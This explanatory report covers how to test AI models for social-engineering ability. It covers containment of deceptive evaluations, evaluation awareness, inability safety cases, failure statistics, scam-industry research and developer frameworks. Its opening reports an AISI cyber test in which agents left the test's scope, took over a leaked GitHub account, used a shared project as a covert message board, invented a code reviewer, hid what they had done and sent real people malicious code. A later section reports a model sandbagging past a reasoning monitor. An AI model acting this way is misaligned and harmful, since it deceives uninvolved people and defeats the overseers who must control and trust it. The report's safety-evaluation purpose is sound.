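The runs also affected one another. In a separate run, Mythos 5 left an access token for a GitHub account on a public page. Agents in other runs found it, took over the account and used a shared project as a message board. GPT-5.6 Sol later recovered the same token. This is a safety problem, and it also affects measurement because the 122 runs were no longer independent, and success with help from an earlier agent's account doesn't show what an agent can do alone.

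The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged traffic leaving through the anonymity network Tor. The evaluation had no real-time monitoring of its own. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the discovery. They later reviewed all 122 runs, which contained 212,840 messages, and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. AISI also said it was auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour.

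AISI's counts imply that Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). These rates come from one flawed test whose runs influenced each other, so they are poor estimates of how often either model would do this elsewhere. AISI also could not tell how far the agents understood that they were acting on real people, and called the evidence so far mixed.

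Outside experts disagreed about how surprising this was. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with internet access and no filters attacked real targets. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute made a similar point in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, was more worried that agents from several developers keep choosing unauthorised routes when these look useful. Both views have some support here, because the setup made the behaviour possible, but nobody told the agent to invent a reviewer or conceal what it had done.

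AISI said it planned to have METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, conduct an independent review, and that the two were still settling its scope. METR does not appear to have published that review by early December 2026. AISI itself published two follow-ups in October, one on changes to its evaluation security and one on why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reviews a different incident from the same summer, in which OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

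### Containing a test that asks for deception

Unlike the AISI test, the badge reset calls for deception, so its evaluator has more reason to assume that the model will try to deceive anyone it can reach. The evaluator should therefore make sure that the model cannot reach any real people.

The safest arrangement is a closed network, in which the mail server, search engine and websites all run on the evaluator's machines and no traffic leaves. *The Long Con on the Web* (2026) shows that this can be done on a reasonable scale. It tested whether fraudulent web content can deceive coding agents, using a local search engine and 56 simulated company systems, and kept all traffic inside the network. It measured separately whether agents could find such content on the public web. Other evaluators could divide their tests in the same way, using the live internet only for a part that involves no deception.

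The agent can get its software tools from a local copy, so it doesn't need open internet access to download them. That copy should be read-only so that agents can't use it to exchange messages. According to Scientific American, the OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face attack had turned an internal store of software packages into a message board. Each run should also start in a fresh environment, with no files or accounts from earlier runs.

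Every person, company and web domain in the test should be invented. The AISI case shows that invented names can still lead to real people, so the evaluator should search for each name beforehand and replace any already in use. Internet standards reserve some domain endings, such as ".test", so that no real website can use them. If these look too artificial, the evaluator can register a plausible domain and leave it empty, so that any message that escapes the test doesn't reach a real company.

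An allow-list adds another barrier. In the badge task, the mail server would deliver messages only to the help desk and a few invented colleagues, and would reject and record messages to any other address. If part of the test has to use a real service, the same list can limit the agent to accounts the evaluator controls. The software has to enforce the list, because the agent could misread or ignore an instruction.

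Explicit instructions are still useful. The prompt for the badge task should state that the model may deceive the simulated help desk, that it may not contact anyone outside the listed systems, and what it should do if it cannot find a permitted solution. Every rejected message is then also evidence about how the model treats limits, because the evaluator can rule out that the model was never told about them.

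Live monitoring catches problems the other measures miss. "You just don't test without monitoring," Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American. In a scripted task, nobody is waiting for a reply, so software can hold each message until it is checked, and a person can pause the run without affecting the measurement. The evaluator should test the monitor beforehand by planting a few forbidden actions and seeing whether it catches them.

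But a monitor is a poor substitute for a closed network. If it catches 95% of messages to outsiders and an agent tries to send 20, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An agent that works for 30 hours can try to send far more than 20.

Before the test begins, a person or a simple program should complete the task by the intended route, using the same prompt and settings as the models. AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions, and is adding checks that its tasks are solvable. These checks also protect the results. If one of the three facts about the employee is missing from the website, every model will fail to get the badge, and the evaluator may conclude that the models lack a skill they had no chance to use.

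The evaluator also needs a plan in case containment fails. The plan should name the person who can stop every run, explain how to revoke accounts and preserve logs, and list contacts at the companies whose services an agent might reach. Most importantly, it should say who will tell the people affected, and how soon. Anyone the agent contacts becomes the target of a deception they never agreed to, and an employee who has argued for a day with a fake reviewer deserves to know what happened even if no harm resulted.

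Organisations that have run similar tests should check their old transcripts as well. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) reports that an initial scan of METR's own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

### When the model suspects a test

Closed networks and invented people make a test safer, but they also make it easier for a model to recognise that it may be in a test, which is called evaluation awareness. In the badge task, a model could notice that the company has no history on the wider web, that its staff have almost no old emails, and that the help desk answers within seconds at three in the morning.

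Models sometimes suspect that a simulated scenario is a test. *ScamWorld* (2026) sends agents to simulated scam websites to see whether they can be deceived. Some agents speculated that they were being evaluated, most often Gemini 3.8 Flash, which did so in 70% of its episodes. These agents were the targets of deception, so the figure may not apply to a model that is deceiving a scripted target. An agent that speculates about being tested is also not necessarily convinced of it.

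Suspecting a test could make a model deceive either less or more. It may refuse or make a half-hearted attempt if it thinks evaluators are watching, because its training has rewarded good behaviour in tests. But it may also deceive the help-desk worker more freely if it thinks she is fictional, since no one would be hurt. The AISI incident fits this second explanation, because the agent treated real developers as part of the exercise. If that is what happened, a model's strong belief that everything is a test can be dangerous when the test is not properly closed off from real people.

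Evaluators can search the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but comparing those runs with the others is not enough to show that suspicion changed its behavior. Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of the runs in which it mentions a test and 60% of the rest. Suspicion may have made it hold back, or runs that go badly may last longer and give it more time to notice something odd. A model may also suspect a test without writing it down.

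A randomised comparison would be more informative. The evaluator could tell the model in a random half of the runs that every person in the environment is simulated, and say nothing about this in the other half. If the model succeeds more often when told, uncertainty about the target was probably lowering its success rate. If there is no difference, knowing may not affect success, or the model may have guessed without being told. The evaluator would struggle to rule out guessing if the model suspects a test in most runs, and so could also vary the clues that the environment is simulated, for example by giving some runs a company with years of old emails and a help desk that takes an hour to reply.

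Many of these improvements don't require contact with the outside world. The evaluator can fill the network with irrelevant messages, scripted colleagues who answer the wrong question, and saved copies of ordinary web pages. AISI similarly plans to use fine-grained network controls to limit its agents while keeping as much realism as it can. But some sources of realism, such as a live search engine or a maintainer who is truly undecided, exist only outside the network, and a test that requires deception should do without them.

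A test of willingness loses most of its value if the model knows that nobody can be hurt, because the result no longer shows how it would treat a real person. A test of ability needs only the model's best effort, so the evaluator can tell the model that the people are simulated, provided it still tries. The network then has to prevent the model from reaching real people, because a model that has been told everyone is fictional has no reason to spare a real person.

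## What the tests can contribute to a claim of inability

Suppose a model never gets the badge in any run of a well-contained test. Its developer would like to conclude that the model cannot carry out such an attack and is therefore safe to release, at least in this respect. This is an inability argument, and it has three premises:

1. Elicitation: the evaluator drew out the model's best performance.
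2. Difficulty: the test was at least as easy as the real task.
3. Failure: the model failed the test.

If all three are true, the model cannot do the real task. This inability argument is one kind of safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2024, AI developers relied mainly on inability arguments, according to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one in which the developer claims the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried, then gives evidence that it lacks each dangerous capability on a list. The paper does not claim this sketch would be sound, even for near-term systems.

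*Safety Cases* (2024) sets a stricter standard. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, lists the strategies that could cause unacceptable harm if the model had no restrictions. It then designs proxy tasks that any model capable of those strategies could complete. The model has to fail these tasks even after fine-tuning, extra training aimed at them. The developer must also show that fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability, that the model will stay incapable as it changes during deployment, and that the red team is about as good as real attackers at thinking of strategies.

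That last condition is hard to meet for social engineering. In their research on romance-baiting, Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected scam sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines, and the operations there refine their scripts on real victims. A few evaluators working for a few weeks are unlikely to think of everything these operations have tried.

An argument for inability should not include refusals, although some do. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives two examples of the same type of argument: that a system cannot cause serious harm however anyone modifies it, and that safety training makes it refuse. Only the first is a claim of inability. The second stops being true once an attacker gets around the training.

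### Where each design is weakest

| Design | Weakest premise | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails sent to staff or students | Difficulty | The model sends one email, while a real attacker can answer doubts and try again |
| Informed participants and actors | Difficulty | Warnings make people warier and the lack of stakes makes them less careful, so the test could be easier or harder than the real task |
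| Live conversations with deceived volunteers | Failure | A few dozen volunteers cannot rule out a success rate of several per cent |
| Language model as simulated victim | Difficulty | Some victim models resist attacks that might fool a person |
| Multi-step task with a scripted target | Elicitation | A refusal or unsuitable tools can stop the model before it reaches the target |

Tests with scripted targets can give the best support for a claim of inability, even though they reveal the least about persuasion. A target that always complies is at least as easy to persuade as any real person, so that part of the difficulty premise holds. If a model at its best cannot finish an operation against such a target, it could hardly run the same operation alone against people who might refuse. The claim would cover only attacks that the model runs by itself, because the same model might still write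 excellent messages for a human criminal. The claim is already false for several open models, which got as far as requesting a bank transfer in the romance-scam test.

Elicitation can fail for mundane reasons, such as missing software. In the seven-day experiment, software delayed replies and restarted lapsed chats. Without it, the same model might have failed with every volunteer, and an evaluator could have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the ability.

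A model could also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In tests described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI told Astra to do worse on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught less than 11% of the sandbagged answers, compared with nearly 100% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried this. Astra was following instructions, so the result does not show that it sandbags on its own. But a low score is weaker evidence of inability when the model can sandbag without being caught.

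The system card also includes a useful score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the expert baseline of 80%, but its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct. An evaluator of social engineering could do the same. If a model refuses 20 of 60 attempts and fails the other 40, those results are consistent with a success rate anywhere from zero to 33%, even before allowing for chance.

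### How many failures are enough

Now suppose that the model refuses nothing, tries its best and fails all 60 attempts. Its true success rate, *p*, may still be above zero, because a run of 60 failures has probability (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes such a run only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049, or about 5%

A handy approximation is to divide three by the number of attempts.

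A 5% success rate per target sounds low, but an attacker can try many targets. With 100 independent targets, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994, or 99.4%

To keep that chance below 10%, the success rate per target has to be below about 0.105%, since 1 − 0.9^(1/100) ≈ 0.00105. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 2,850 attempts (3 / 0.00105) with no successes. The number of attempts required grows in proportion to the number of targets, at about 28.5 per target. For a criminal who contacts 10,000 people, the evaluator would need about 285,000 attempts, all of them failures.

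The garden-furniture simulation ran 1,200 conversations for about $18, so 2,850 would cost about $43 at the same rate. Repeating the seven-day experiment that many times would mean deceiving 2,850 volunteers for a week each. A sample that large is practical only with simulated victims, and their resistance is weak evidence of how people would respond.

Those attempts also need to cover enough different pretexts. If the 60 attempts consist of six pretexts tried ten times each, the evaluator learns much less about other pretexts than about those six. If we treat the six as a random sample, failure with all of them is compatible with up to 39% of pretexts working at least occasionally, and a criminal who found one that worked would keep using it.

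The 99.4% depends on the targets being independent, which is often wrong inside one organisation. Suppose each failed attempt has a one in ten chance of prompting an alarm that ends the attack. Each attempt then leads to success 5% of the time and to an alarm 9.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.1), and otherwise the attacker moves on. The chance that a success comes before the alarm is:

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.095) ≈ 0.34, or 34%

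A staff that reports suspicious calls quickly can therefore cut the risk by about two-thirds, even if nobody becomes harder to fool. Targets of a romance scam don't know one another, so they can't protect one another this way, and the 99.4% figure is a better guide to their situation.

Attempts at the same company are also not independent, because they face the same procedures. An average success rate of 5% could mean that every attempt fails at half of companies and 10% of attempts succeed at the other half. An attacker who makes 100 attempts at one randomly chosen company would then succeed at least once about half the time, rather than almost every time. But attackers can switch companies and learn from failed attempts, so evaluators should be cautious about treating this effect as a reason for optimism.

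### Checking the tests against real scams

Whether a test is as easy as the real task depends on what real attackers do. Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of human trafficking, and the other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

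In one operation in Myanmar, 87% of the roughly 300 staff did conversational work, finding targets and building their trust. The rest managed the operation, ran its technology, took the victims' money in the final stage and laundered it. The percentage comes from this one operation, but insiders described the same division of labour more widely. Senior staff took over once a victim trusted the worker, because a mistake at that point could waste weeks of preparation.

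The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024. All 34 people they interviewed from then on said that workers used ChatGPT every day to polish messages, translate them and draft replies from the chat history. Some operations were testing ways for one worker to run several conversations at once. Nobody reported that AI had fully taken over the trust-building stage or a whole scam. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, since trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model by the message. That may have changed since the interviews ended, given that the agents in the December 2026 romance-scam test cost about $0.30 per run.

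These accounts suggest two ways a test could underestimate the danger. Criminals use people and models together, so a model that fails alone may still greatly help a scam worker. They also drop targets who seem poor, doubtful or slow to reply, whereas researchers keep every volunteer who stays, which can make the test harder than the real task. A test could also overestimate the danger. A request to install a free app on the seventh day hardly resembles the stage that scam companies reserve for their most skilled staff, so success with that request does not show that an AI could do the work of those staff.

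The interviews also have limits. The researchers found people through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts. To protect the interviewees, they made no recordings. Low-level workers may know little about what their managers are automating.

*Victim as a Service* describes a way to observe scams as they happen. Its researchers, at the University of California San Diego, knew of no collection of scam transcripts, public or private. Scam-baiters' videos mostly show scams short enough to fit in a video. The researchers therefore built CHATTERBOX, a system that runs social-media accounts for invented victims and uses a language model to reply, only to scammers who contact it first. People oversee the conversations.

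In one example, a scammer praised the victim's posts on Truth Social and, five days later, in only the 12th message, asked to move to another messaging service. Daily chat about meals and exercise followed on WhatsApp, along with a casual question about Bitcoin. On day 12, the scammer pressed the victim to install a trading app from outside the official store. The researchers ended the conversation after 28 days without installing the app.

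On this timetable, a simulation that stops after ten turns would probably end before anyone mentioned money. The seven-day experiment lasted long enough to cover the move to WhatsApp but not the request to install the trading app. One conversation doesn't establish a typical schedule, but CHATTERBOX can collect many more, and evaluators could use them to set the length and pace of their tests. The system can also introduce obstacles, such as a phone that can't run the scammer's app, to see how real scammers respond.

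CHATTERBOX cannot measure how often scams succeed, because its victims are not real and never pay. Some of the scammers' messages may come from language models, because many scam workers use ChatGPT. Researchers who treat the transcripts as a record of unaided human skill could therefore set their human baseline too high.

Developers can also gather evidence by investigating accounts that misuse their models, but the threat reports they publish cover only the misuse they detect. A scam worker's request for a message in the style of an upper-class professional looks ordinary. Most of the 34 insiders also said that workers reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location. If a criminal runs an open-weight model on a private computer, the developer has no account to investigate. The number of reported cases is therefore a minimum, and it can rise because detection has improved.

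### How developers and governments use such tests

OpenAI once treated persuasion as a risk to measure before release. The 2023 beta version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, tracked persuasion on a scale from low to critical, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion, and the company said it would handle it instead through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were divided over the new framework as a whole.

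OpenAI again addressed manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets Californian and European requirements. The framework sets capability tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and says monitoring after release may address the risk better than testing models beforehand.

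Social engineering fits awkwardly into these categories. The framework's examples of manipulation are influence operations and election interference, and its cyber tiers concern software flaws and automated intrusions. Its definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. One study cited in *Victim as a Service* estimated losses to romance-baiting at $75 billion between 2020 and 2024. These losses were spread over many victims, who often lost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars each, so fraud on this scale might never count as a single incident.

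The system card for GPT-6 Astra has the same gap. OpenAI rated Astra's cyber capability as critical, the highest level in its framework, after tests that included finding software flaws, exploiting a browser and an operating system, and carrying out long attacks on simulated networks. The card describes none of these as a test of social engineering. The gap did not lower Astra's rating, but the same tests could understate the risk from a model that is worse at hacking but good at deception.

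Google has kept a threshold for harmful manipulation, which it added to its safety framework in September 2025. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests for it (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). In the studies Google DeepMind (2026) describes, researchers first measure participants' attitudes, then randomly assign them to a comparison without AI, an AI instructed to steer them, or an AI with no explicit instruction to do so. Afterwards, the researchers measure attitudes again, observe behaviour and debrief the participants.

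Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, and this could reasonably result in additional harm on a severe scale. Google calls this level exploratory. A model could be very good at obtaining password resets and still fall below it, though that skill might count towards the separate threshold for cyberattacks.

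Google's framework also states the inability argument almost outright. Google considers the risk acceptable if a model reaches none of the framework's thresholds, because such a model should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm. To allow for error, Google sets lower "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model reaches the real ones. These help when capabilities improve gradually, but not when the test is harder than the real task, because then the alert will come late as well.

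Anthropic's figure of 97% appropriate responses in simulated romance scams measures willingness. Government testers often try to measure a model's maximum ability instead. AISI did so in its July 2026 cyber test, but that test was about hacking and produced evidence on social engineering only by accident. An agent invented a code reviewer. It also sent people messages and files through an online file-transfer service, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. AISI said it had never before seen a model target real people with social engineering.

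### Whether to test for the ability or assume it

One reason to test social engineering separately is that other tests do not cover it. A model may become much better at calming a suspicious help-desk worker without becoming better at exploiting software, so a developer that measures only the software skill could release the improved model without noticing the change. Monitoring after release would reveal the improvement only after people had been harmed, and only if someone detected the misuse.

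Supporters of testing can add that "the model is capable" is too vague to plan with. A bank deciding whether to delay large transfers by an hour or a day needs to know how long an AI can keep a victim convinced. A company choosing between training its staff and replacing telephone resets needs to know how well staff resist an AI caller after training. The AISI incident also supports testing, since the test revealed that agents would invent colleagues to get their code approved, which nobody had predicted.

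The opposing view holds that developers and defenders should assume that models are capable of social engineering and rely on technical safeguards. Scam companies already take large sums from victims by training recruits with no experience and giving them scripts to copy and paste. A model could do harm just by matching those recruits. Even if tests proved that one model lacked the ability, the help desk would still be exposed to human criminals, as it was before language models existed.

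On this view, defences that work whoever the attacker is are a better use of money than testing, which also raises ethical problems. A login key that checks the website's address will not work on a fake page, however convincing the email was. A help desk that calls employees back on a registered number is harder to fool by impersonating an employee. In the account of its incident, AISI says that the margin of safety in several cases rested on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier", which also supports this view.

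There is a precedent for acting on an assumption. In August 2026, before it had finished assessing Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. More generally, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had.

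For a safety case, the second view is more convincing. Models have already deceived volunteers for a week, obtained private details in role-played phone calls, and written phishing emails that university staff acted on. None of these results shows how often a real victim would lose money, but together they are enough to reject a general claim of inability for current frontier models. A narrower claim, such as that a model cannot run an entire romance scam alone, is still possible, but supporting it would require strong elicitation and far more attempts than anyone has made.

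Technical safeguards aren't enough, however, because people decide when to make exceptions to them. An employee who loses her login key has to call someone, and the Scattered Spider group got into companies by imitating such calls. Romance scams are even harder to block, since the victim logs in properly and sends the money willingly. A bank can delay the payment and warn the customer, but the warning's effect depends on how much she trusts the scammer who told her to ignore it.

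Tests are useful for measuring how much a model adds to such attacks, which is easier than determining whether it has any ability at all. Suppose practised scammers succeed in 20% of conversations without a model, and the developer claims that its model raises this by less than five percentage points. If the model adds nothing, a study with about 790 conversations with the model and 790 without it would have an 80% chance of supporting the claim. That is a large study, but supporting a claim of inability would require far more failed attempts, and a few successes would not refute the developer's claim.
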